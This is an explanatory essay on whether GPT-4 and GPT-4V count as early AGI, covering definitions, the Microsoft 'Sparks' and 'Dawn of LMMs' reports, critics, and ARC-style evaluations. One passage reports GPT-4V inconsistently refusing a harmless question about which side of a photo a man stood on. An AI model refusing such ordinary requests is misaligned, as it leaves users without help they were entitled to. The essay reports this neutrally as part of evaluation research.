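# Whether GPT-4V and Similar Models Count as Early AGI, and the Dispute over Moving Goalposts

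## What AGI, GPT-4V and "moving the goalposts" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad competence across most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Researchers have never agreed how broad or strong that competence must be. The disagreement became a public dispute in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a model that writes text, and then GPT-4V, the version that also accepts images. Some researchers called such models a first, crude form of AGI. Others replied that the models only imitate their training data. Each side has since accused the other of "moving the goalposts", or changing the standard for AGI. Enthusiasts say sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, while sceptics say enthusiasts lower it until their newest model qualifies.

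Whether either charge is fair depends partly on what people meant by AGI before any machine looked like a candidate.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that automated arms production would destabilise relations between great powers. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation that needs intelligence. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

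The phrase spread from another source, a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he preferred it to the existing term, "strong AI". That term seemed to dismiss other AI, such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, as weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

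Deep Blue was also the kind of system the new term contrasted with. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction by researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games. Wang (2007), a member of the AGI community, reports in the online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* that many members regard AGI as simply the original AI, with a G added because work on specific problems had taken over the old name. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative", since it implied that everyone outside the group was working on trivia.

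For these founders, "general" described a system's potential to learn. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that an AGI need not be able to solve every kind of problem, but should have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". A system could therefore meet this standard when first switched on, even if it knew almost nothing, and passing many exams would not be enough to meet it.

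The meaning of AGI has since narrowed for some people and become more demanding for others. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. Mitchell notes that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with objects. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes a further narrowing, first to whatever a person can do at a computer and then to the economically valuable part of that. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who say AGI now mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness.

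### Four families of definition

The most familiar definitions of AGI compare a machine with people across cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually exact one, in which an AGI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores a machine on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human cognition based on a century of ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a machine that scores 100% is an AGI. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" also compares machines with people, but it defines a series of levels instead of a single threshold.

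Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, leave people out of the definition altogether. For them intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment in E, the set of all computable environments (with a technical limit on the total reward), and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more, though all have some weight.

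Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue as an example. Its V is very high for chess, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue performs very badly everywhere else, so its total is very low. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program earns at least a little reward in almost any environment. The measure is a scale with no point at which AGI begins. No one can calculate it exactly, because K is uncomputable, and Legg and Hutter do not know how well a human would do.

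The third family is about learning. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what its designers built in and how much experience it has had. He objects to using scores on particular tasks as the measure because, with unlimited training data or enough knowledge built in by hand, a system can reach any level of skill at a task and still be unable to cope with anything else.

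OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not depend on how a system learns or whether its abilities resemble a person's.

### What GPT-4V is

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network uses the lists for all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write an answer, the trained model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

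A second round of training makes the model more useful. Human trainers judge its answers, and developers adjust the weights towards the kinds of answer the trainers prefer. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model, but it can still take on an unfamiliar task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

Developers have to convert pictures into a form that a language model can process alongside words. In a common design, they cut the image into small squares, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 by 16. An additional network, the image encoder, turns the squares into lists of numbers, each as long as the list for a word. The language model then receives the lists for the picture and the user's question as one sequence, and predicts the next token as before. A model that takes in more than one kind of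 data in this way is called multimodal.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document released with the model, does not describe how GPT-4V performs this conversion, so the common design shows how such models generally work but may not match GPT-4V in detail. OpenAI does say that the model learned to predict the next word in documents, using a large dataset of text and images, and then went through the round of human feedback. OpenAI finished training it in 2022, gave a few users early access in March 2023 and released it widely that September. GPT-4V is thus GPT-4 with its image input made available, and OpenAI does not present it as a successor.

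### One model under the four definitions

Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-4 a score of 27%, with zero for reasoning about novel problems, storing new long-term memories and visual processing. It is clearly not AGI by their definition. Because GPT-4V can process images, the 27% does not apply to it, but full marks for vision would add only ten points. DeepMind's definition also compares AI with humans, but it uses a different comparison group and leads to a different answer. Its lowest grade, "Emerging AGI", requires a system to match or somewhat exceed an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the DeepMind researchers placed ChatGPT there in 2023.

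GPT-4V would presumably score far above Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's measure, since it can make some progress on a huge variety of requests. But the measure has no pass mark, so it can compare the two systems without determining whether either is AGI. A follower of Chollet would say that the model's exam results show little about its intelligence, because OpenAI trained it on a large part of the internet, and that what matters is how it performs on tasks this training did not prepare it for. The 2023 model also did not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's own charter, which requires a system to be "highly autonomous", because it only responded to requests.

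Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar exercise on the bolder claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on graded capability, human ability tests and skill acquisition did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored the claim against them alone, so the fine detail deserves some caution, but the overall split is hard to dispute because the definitions measure different things.

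*Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that the companies' definitions could compare the machine with the best human at each task, a randomly chosen human, the human average, or even humanity as a whole. It also matters whether the machine must outperform humans at all tasks, most or some. Two people can therefore agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, without either having changed position.

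For a long time, the lack of a shared definition of AGI did little harm. In 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared the situation to a long drive, where the boundaries of the destination matter only on arrival. People driving from Edinburgh to London do not need to settle whether Watford counts as London, though they may start to argue about it once they are outside Watford. The comparison explains how researchers could use the term for twenty years without agreeing on what it meant. It fits 2023 less well, because part of the dispute over GPT-4V was whether it was anywhere near AGI.

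### What counts as moving the goalposts

A person moves the goalposts by accepting a criterion as sufficient and then replacing it after a machine has met it, or by lowering a criterion so that a machine counts as having met it. Sceptics are usually accused of the first and enthusiasts of the second. Neither has to be dishonest. For example, someone may learn from a machine's success that the test was a poor one, and admit it. People often use the phrase for any change in what someone finds impressive, which is too loose to support an accusation.

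Four questions decide whether the charge sticks in a given case:

1. Who set the criterion, and when?
2. Did that person offer it as sufficient for intelligence, or only as an indicator?
3. Did a system meet the criterion as written?
4. What did the same person say afterwards?

Whether a critic has moved the goalposts depends mostly on whether the original test was offered as a sufficient criterion or as an indicator. Passing a sufficient criterion is supposed to settle whether a system is AGI, while passing an indicator is only some evidence that it is. Critics of AI have often said things of the form "no AGI lacks X", where X might be skill at chess or the ability to explain a joke. It does not follow that whatever has X is AGI. Every competent surgeon knows anatomy, but a person who passes an anatomy exam is not yet a surgeon, and an examiner who then asks to see them operate has not moved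 the goalposts. A critic who said only that machines could not do X, and who now says that X is not enough, may have made a bad prediction, which is a different fault from moving the goalposts.

Chollet explains why skill and intelligence are so easily confused. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which they could have applied to much else. Skill at chess is therefore decent evidence of intelligence in people, but not in a machine engineered to play chess. Chollet concludes that no skill at any task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. This is how he answers talk of an "AI effect", the supposed habit of no longer calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. His reply would be too convenient if it excused sceptics from naming a test they would accept. Chollet did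 name one, so the four questions apply to him too.

The first and fourth questions matter because different sceptics set different tests. Suppose that in 1990 Anna says a machine would need real intelligence to beat the world chess champion, while Boris says chess proves nothing and the true test is conversation. After Deep Blue wins in 1997, Anna concedes or loses interest. Boris keeps saying what he always said, and he is now the one journalists call. Anyone who treats the sceptics as a single party will think they have swapped chess for conversation, although neither of them changed their test. This happens systematically, because critics tend to fall silent once machines pass their tests, which leaves the critics whose tests machines haven't passed. The same effect works against enthusiasts, because those with the lowest bar for AGI announce it first, and their whole side then seems to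 have lowered the bar.

Showing that someone moved the goalposts requires two dated statements from a named speaker, which general complaints tend to leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost" whose criteria continually shift, but they do not name anyone who shifted them. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between human and machine with every advance, which blames the whole profession. Such complaints may be true of some people.

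Organisations are a partial exception, since they publish criteria in their own name. OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI, one in its charter and another in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, which defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A highly intelligent system that acted only on request might meet this definition but not the charter's. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but uses neither definition.

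## What GPT-4 and GPT-4V were shown to do in 2023

The first claims that these models were an early form of AGI rested largely on two long reports from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and had early versions of both models. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues, examined GPT-4 and was published in March 2023, the month OpenAI announced the model. That September, *The Dawn of LMMs* (large multimodal models), by Yang, Li and colleagues, examined GPT-4V. Both reports consist mostly of examples, each with a request, the model's answer and the researchers' comments.

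Bubeck's team tested an early version of GPT-4 that took in and produced only text, so *Sparks* offers no evidence about how well GPT-4V handles images.

### Why Bubeck's team did not rely on benchmarks

Bubeck and colleagues took their definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The psychologists described intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. The definition lists human abilities but includes no scale for measuring them and no threshold for counting as intelligent.

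In a 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast, Bubeck described intelligence even more loosely. He thought people recognise it when they see it but find it very hard to define. He also rejected the idea that a general intelligence must handle every environment, or do so optimally, since humans do neither. His view differs greatly from that of Legg and Hutter, whose definition counts every computable environment.

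Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bubeck avoided them mainly because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, which might have included the questions. He had direct evidence of this for BIG-bench, a large collection of tests in which Google had hidden a code as a check on whether a model had trained on it. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, and Bubeck concluded that its training data included all of BIG-bench. The code shows only that the data included some of the files, but researchers could no longer safely assume that the tests were new to GPT-4.

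Exams written for people had a different flaw, because they don't test abilities that human candidates are assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for programming jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and outscored every human user of the practice website on the Amazon interview. Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4, because an interviewer assumes the candidate will remember today's work tomorrow. Open-ended tasks were also hard to score. If a benchmark contains a film review by a person and the model writes a very different one, it is unclear whether the model should lose marks, especially if its review is better.

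So the team made up tasks that they thought nobody had ever put online.

### The unicorn, the eggs and the cat

Bubeck, whose young daughter loves unicorns, asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical documents. A text-only model can attempt this because a TikZ drawing is written as code that puts shapes at given positions. The result, which Bubeck later showed to a reporter for This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, was crude, with an oval body and head, four rectangles for legs, little squares for hooves, a mane and a small yellow triangle for the horn. But everything was in roughly the right place, and Bubeck was sure that nobody had posted a unicorn in TikZ, since nobody would have a reason to write one.

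Ece Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised the code for a unicorn drawing. The team deleted the code for the horn, turned the animal to face the other way and asked a fresh session of GPT-4 to add a horn to the altered code. GPT-4 put the new horn on the head. This is a better test than asking for the original drawing, because a memorised unicorn would be of little help in finding the head of a reversed one, so the model had to work out the position from the code it was given.

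Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. Bubeck's team compared GPT-4's answer with one from the older model behind ChatGPT, which gave the unworkable suggestion of balancing the nail on the bottle and then putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 put the book at the bottom, the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, the laptop on the eggs, then the bottle, and the nail on the bottle cap with its point upwards. The comparison is useful because both models had presumably trained on plenty of text about eggs and laptops, but only GPT-4 produced a plausible stack. However, the test used only one set of objects, and the researchers judged the answer by eye.

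Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was most affected by a puzzle about a cat. John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. Asked where each of them thinks the cat is when they return, GPT-4 answered correctly that John would expect the basket and Mark the box. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box, and that the box and the basket think nothing because they are not sentient. By the team's own standard, this is weaker evidence than the unicorn, because psychologists have long used such puzzles to test whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs, and training data drawn from much of the internet would have included many of them.

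Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that GPT-4 also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, a program that estimates a person's diabetes risk from blood tests and other data, and a letter from Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron for president of the United States. Bubeck also found that GPT-4 could solve a problem using a software tool he had invented and described to it in ordinary English.

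### What GPT-4 could not do

GPT-4 was terrible at tic-tac-toe and made mistakes in simple addition. It also confidently placed a McDonald's at gate C2 of Seattle's airport, when it is at B3.

Bubeck regarded planning as a more serious weakness. He would give GPT-4 a short calculation, such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, and ask which single digit to change to alter the result in a certain way. A person would try different digits and check each result, but GPT-4 named one more or less at random. Its wrong answer then became part of the text from which it predicted its next words, and it went on to justify the mistake. Its arithmetic improved somewhat when Bubeck asked it to write out every step, which fits his explanation, since it could then build on the written steps.

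GPT-4 also retained nothing between sessions, so a user who taught it a new tool one day had to explain it again the next. The psychologists' definition of intelligence that the team used includes both planning and learning from experience, so GPT-4 fell short of it in at least two respects. This is why Bubeck accepted his interviewer's distinction between "lowercase" AGI, which he thought GPT-4 had, and "uppercase" AGI.

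He also told Microsoft Research's podcast that he thought GPT-4 would qualify as uppercase AGI if it had memory and could learn new concepts. This is unusually helpful in a dispute about moving goalposts because a named person gave a sufficient criterion on a known date, although he did not say how much memory or learning would be enough. For an unambiguous demonstration, he suggested that a model should prove theorems that humans could not, which was beyond GPT-4. One of his examples was GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

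### The objections to Sparks

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were turning the research paper into a PR pitch. He noted that Bubeck's team had admitted in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal. Bubeck and Lee said they had been unsure how to describe what they saw, and chose the title "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Wired in *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper contained interesting phenomena followed by "really over-the-top claims".

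The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought the central claim was too vague to mean anything, and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early, incomplete AGI. The comparison is a bit unfair, since a calculator cannot attempt any of the tasks above. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, Marcus also objected that OpenAI had revealed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, an objection that is much harder to answer. Without that information, outsiders could not check whether the model was reasoning or recalling, or whether Bubeck was right to believe that his unicorn was new. Marcus passed on a related worry from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data, in which case a question might no longer be new to the model after someone had tried it.

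Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments on the same model. Bubeck's team had used GPT-4 before OpenAI tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Failing to get a decent drawing of a unicorn from the public model therefore did not refute the paper, because the difference between the versions could always explain the failure.

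Emily Bender, a linguist, raised a different problem in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the podcast she hosts with Alex Hanna. She had skimmed the paper rather than read all 150-odd pages. She argued that the tests lacked construct validity, meaning nobody had shown that they measured intelligence in a language model. We may learn something about a future lawyer from a bar exam because we know roughly how human knowledge of the law relates to legal work. Nobody had established a similar relation for GPT-4. The objection is strong against exams and familiar puzzles, but weaker against the missing horn test, because the team changed that task to rule out a specific rival explanation.

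Bender also disliked the source of the definition. The psychologists wrote their statement to defend mainstream intelligence research in the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ that she and Hanna consider racist. That is a reason to be wary of the statement's claims about race and IQ, but it does not make reasoning, planning and learning a bad list of abilities.

Several members of the team had started as doubters. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, compared earlier models to his wife, a psychologist who once passed for a mathematician by repeating a technical phrase she had overheard. He expected a longer conversation to show that GPT-4 didn't understand mathematics either. He changed his mind after many long discussions of advanced mathematics with it, though he told This American Life that he might prefer to say GPT-4 could accomplish what an intelligent person can, without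 calling it intelligent. His new view deserves some weight, but other researchers cannot inspect the conversations that led to it.

Bubeck wanted to run small experiments on models whose training data the researchers control. He thought that watching GPT-4 would not explain it, and compared this to working out the phases of water by staring at a waterfall. His group had already run one such experiment, training one network on systems of equations with three variables and another on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first could not solve systems with four variables, but the second could solve systems with four and five. The experiment addressed a much narrower question than whether GPT-4 is intelligent, but the researchers knew exactly what data each network was trained on.

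### What Yang and colleagues showed with images

Yang and colleagues had similar reasons for putting benchmarks aside. They did not know what was in the training data, and GPT-4V's descriptions of images were often richer than the reference captions used to score them. They also took more explicit precautions, writing their questions from scratch, trying to use images that were not online or that dated from after April 2023, and often asking the model to explain its answer. They mostly worked "zero-shot", giving instructions but no solved examples, because an example can give hints.

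GPT-4V accepted text alone, a single image with text, or several images and pieces of text in any order. Earlier models were much more restrictive about how users could combine images and text. GPT-4V found the tax on each of three photographed receipts and correctly added the amounts to $50.53. When shown photographs of a table and a menu, it counted two beers on the table, found the $6 price on the menu and answered that they cost $12.

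GPT-4V could also follow marks that a user drew on a picture. When Yang and colleagues highlighted one number in a dense table of results, it identified the number and gave its row and column. They drew arrows to a side and an angle of a right-angled triangle, and it calculated both. This is useful because pointing to one number among 200 is often easier than describing it.

A test with a speedometer shows how in-context learning worked with images, and how much help GPT-4V sometimes needed. Researchers gave the model a picture of a speedometer showing about 9 mph. With four different zero-shot prompts, it answered 22, 30, 40 and 40 mph. They then added a solved example, which showed a different speedometer and explained how to read it. GPT-4V answered 71 or 49, depending on which example they used. When the prompt included both examples, it answered 9.

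GPT-4V learned from the examples to some extent, but it also reused the wording of one of them. That example explained that the needle was close to 30, the midpoint between 20 and 40, "but not quite 30 yet", which made the answer 29. GPT-4V reached its correct answer of 9 with the same wording, saying the needle was close to 10 but not quite there. When it had only that example, it applied the wording to the wrong part of the dial and answered 49. The second example helped it find the right pair of numbers on the dial.

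The other example was a chart of American petrol prices, with one coloured line for each year from 2019 to 2023. Yang and colleagues asked which year had the highest price in June. The model had to find June, compare the lines and match the colour of the highest one to a year. With no solved examples, GPT-4V answered 2021 and gave the price as $3.32, a figure highlighted elsewhere on the chart. With one, it answered 2023, just after stating that the data stopped in January 2023 and that only four years had a figure for June. With two, it gave the correct answer, 2022.

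Even then, GPT-4V's reasoning was shaky. It matched black to 2020 and orange to 2019 in its second-to-last answer, then swapped them in its last, so it misread the legend at least once. A random guess among the four possible years would also be right a quarter of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4V's abstract reasoning with a two-by-two grid that had one picture missing. The left column had a shape at the top and the same shape with a dot in it below, and the right column had a star at the top. When asked what was missing, GPT-4V gave a vague answer about diamonds and stars. It correctly described a star with a dot when asked to find the pattern in the left column first and then apply it to the star, but that prompt contained most of the solution. The team also tried items from two human intelligence tests, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale and Raven's Progressive Matrices, in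 which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. They presented Raven's puzzles both as a whole page and as separate pictures. These few items cannot give the model an IQ, which compares a person's results on a full test with those of a large sample of other people.

### What OpenAI found wrong with GPT-4V

Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI asked outside experts to look for failures. They found that it sometimes merged two nearby labels in a scientific diagram into a term that does not exist. It missed letters and mathematical symbols, and could fail to recognise positions and what colours stood for. It misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures. When it was shown two state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

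Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people, tested GPT-4V for describing photographs, and by September its 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. One tester reported that the model had very confidently described an item that was not on the menu.

Medical images offer the most direct comparison between the two approaches. Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4V a dental X-ray, and it gave a sensible explanation of why the wisdom teeth might need to come out. OpenAI's medical testers found that the model could answer the same question about a scan correctly one time and wrongly the next, and that it made mistakes about which side of the body a scan showed. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was not fit for any medical use. The findings are compatible, but a reader who saw only the X-ray example would greatly overestimate the model. OpenAI's examples are also selected, since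 the testers were looking for failures.

### How much a chosen example can prove

Yang and colleagues said they chose examples to show abilities that people might overlook after a few failed attempts, and they warned that some of the harder cases might work only with a specially designed prompt. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023) describes their report as a set of practical observations and strategies, and lists the model's results on academic tests separately.

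Showing only a model's successes can make it look more capable than it is. Yang and colleagues used five different prompts to ask GPT-4V to count 11 apples in a photograph. The first two produced 12. The third produced the right total, but only because the model undercounted one row and overcounted another. The fourth produced 15. The fifth told the model that it was an expert in counting and should make sure it had the right answer, and this time it counted every row correctly. Yang and colleagues printed all five attempts and used the fifth prompt's technique elsewhere in the report.

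The arithmetic of this is simple. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For a model that is right one time in five, five attempts give a 67% chance of a success to print.

A single success can still be strong evidence of an ability if it would be very unlikely without that ability. A model could guess the right year out of four on the petrol chart, but it would not draw a recognisable unicorn by luck. The horn experiment is therefore stronger evidence, although both are chosen examples.

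The reports are good evidence that the model's abilities were broad. The same model could write working code, track who knew what about a cat, add up the tax on photographed receipts and read a highlighted number in a table. Deep Blue could not have attempted any of these. The selection of examples does little to weaken this claim, because one genuine success of each kind is enough to show that the model has some ability there. Readers who think that range makes intelligence general, a view behind the later 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, can reasonably treat the reports as support.

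But most definitions of AGI also require a level of performance, and the reports offer very little evidence of it. Yang and colleagues wrote of "impressive human-level capabilities" in many domains but included almost no scores to compare with a person's. Even DeepMind's lowest grade, Emerging AGI, requires a comparison with unskilled humans. To make that comparison, researchers must choose tasks before anyone knows how the model will do, measure its success rate, and have people attempt the same tasks. Other researchers began to report scores by testing GPT-4V on fixed sets of images, some of which it handled badly.

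## Where GPT-4V failed, and how later models do on similar tests

Some of GPT-4V's most striking failures came on puzzles made of small grids of coloured squares. Almost any adult can solve them, and they need no knowledge of language or the world. Chollet devised the format in 2019 for his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which tests how well a solver can work out a new rule from very few examples.

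### How the grid puzzles work

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually two to four. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to one more input, the test grid. Here is a tiny example, simplified from a real puzzle:

| | Input | Output | The same grids as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | blue, red, green | red | 1 2 3 → 2 |
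| Example 2 | grey, grey, yellow, grey, grey | yellow | 5 5 4 5 5 → 4 |
| Test | green, blue, red | ? | 3 1 2 → ? |

From example 1 alone, the rule could be "keep the red square" or "keep the second square". Neither works for example 2, which has no red square and whose second square is grey. "Keep the middle square" fits both examples, and it gives blue for the test grid. Most puzzles are larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 squares, and many have rules about objects, such as "remove the top and bottom shapes".

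The last column shows how researchers give these puzzles to a model that only reads text. They replace each colour with a number and write out each row as a list.

In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Melanie Mitchell and a colleague published an easier collection called ConceptARC. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, which researchers usually count as separate puzzles, for a total of 480. Each concept appears in several variations because a solver who can handle them all has probably grasped the concept rather than got lucky with one puzzle.

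### GPT-4V on the simplest puzzles

In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) first tested the text-only GPT-4, giving it detailed instructions, a solved example and up to three guesses per puzzle, as many as people had in the original study. GPT-4 solved 33% of the 480 puzzles, while people solved 91%. It had solved at most 25% with a simpler prompt in the original study, so better instructions helped, but most of the gap between GPT-4 and people remained.

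GPT-4 also scored lower than a much simpler program, which solved 52% of ConceptARC by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The program had previously won a competition on ARC puzzles. It could do nothing except grid puzzles, so a high score on them does not prove general intelligence. A low score is still informative, because a system with broad human-level reasoning should be able to solve easy puzzles.

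Testing GPT-4V on the full set would have cost too much, so Mitchell's team used the 48 simplest puzzles. The original study gave each participant three of these as an attention check and excluded the 12 people out of 482 who failed at least two. People solved 95% of the 48 puzzles. Text-only GPT-4 solved 69% or 65%, depending on the setting that controls randomness in its word choice. GPT-4V, which received the grids as pictures, solved 25% without a solved example and 23% with one, so it would have failed the attention check about five times in six.

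GPT-4V did much worse when given pictures than GPT-4 had done with lists of numbers. One defence of GPT-4 had been that comparing it with people was unfair, because people saw pictures and the model didn't.

GPT-4V's 25% score depends on at least two abilities, reading the grid from the picture and finding the rule. GPT-4V is GPT-4 with image input, and GPT-4 solved over two-thirds of the same puzzles when it received them as numbers. GPT-4V therefore probably failed many of the puzzles because it misread the grid, not because it couldn't find the rule. Mitchell and colleagues found that it could not reliably convert a picture of a grid into a list of its colours, so they let it describe its answer in words and give the dimensions, whereas text-only GPT-4 had to produce the exact grid. This difference in answer format probably favoured GPT-4V, so it is unlikely to explain the low score.

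The scores also didn't fully reflect GPT-4V's reasoning. A correct description counted as a success even if GPT-4V had stated the wrong rule, and a wrong description counted as a failure even if the rule was correct. The results were unstable. GPT-4V solved 12 of the 48 puzzles without the solved example and 11 with it, but it solved only seven both times, so changing the prompt and the software changed the outcome on nine puzzles. Some of its wrong answers contained details copied from the solved example.

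Mitchell's team concluded that neither version of GPT-4 had developed robust, humanlike abstraction. The text results support this well, because GPT-4 solved only a third of the puzzles even though they required no vision. The image results add little support, though they show that GPT-4V was bad at perceiving grids.

### Reading, refusing and spotting differences

A month earlier, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the Harbin Institute of Technology had tried to measure a wider range of abilities. For *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, they assembled 656 test items and marked the answers by hand. GPT-4V did well on most ordinary questions about images. It got 20 out of 20 on questions that required reading English text in a picture, 18 out of 20 on questions that needed outside knowledge, and 17 out of 20 on illustrated science questions.

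On the English reading test, GPT-4V got a perfect score when marked by hand, but the usual automatic marking gave it zero because it answered in full sentences. For example, the expected answer to a question about boats under an aeroplane was "sailboat". GPT-4V replied that the watercraft underneath were sailboats, which was marked wrong because the marking program accepted only an exact match.

Other failures were real. Wu and colleagues showed GPT-4V ten pictures of a single Chinese character and ten of exam questions in Chinese, and it read none of them correctly. One exam question was about what happens in a mammal's body when it goes without water. GPT-4V transcribed it as a fluent but invented question about converting units of length. A user who could not read Chinese would have had no way to notice the error.

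GPT-4V also struggled with spot-the-difference puzzles. On the easiest one, two drawings of an elephant with ten differences, it listed ten but got only three right. When the researchers divided the picture into labelled blocks and asked where each difference was, it got only one right. Both times it wrongly claimed that the elephant's tail pointed up in one of the drawings.

GPT-4V scored 11 out of 20 on one set of questions, partly because it refused to answer four. OpenAI had trained it not to identify people or comment on sensitive traits, but it did so inconsistently. It refused to say which side of a photo "the male person" was on, but answered the same kind of question about a female pedestrian. These refusals come from how OpenAI trained the model to behave, so it would be a mistake to count them as failures of vision. With three solved examples in the prompt, its score rose to 16.

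Wu's team also tested whether adding vision to a model improved its answers about the physical world. They gave GPT-4V and text-only GPT-4 the same 60 questions about falling, colliding and sliding objects, attaching a blank white image for GPT-4V. GPT-4V got 46 right and GPT-4 got 48, so adding vision brought no apparent benefit. On three 20-question tests of language and common sense, GPT-4V got between one and four fewer answers right than GPT-4. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, although all three point the same way. Samples this small can show that GPT-4V could not read Chinese characters, but they are too small to measure slight differences between models.

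### Right answers and right rules

By 2025 the leading companies had "reasoning models", trained to write out their working at length before answering. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell and Moskvichev, gave all 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three of these models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one try per puzzle. In some runs it could write and execute Python code, for example to measure an image.

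| | Puzzles as text | Puzzles as images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 5% | 7% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not tested |

The human score is lower than the 91% above because it counts only people's first tries. By that measure, o3 working from text scored higher than people working from pictures. GPT-4 had scored far lower two years earlier.

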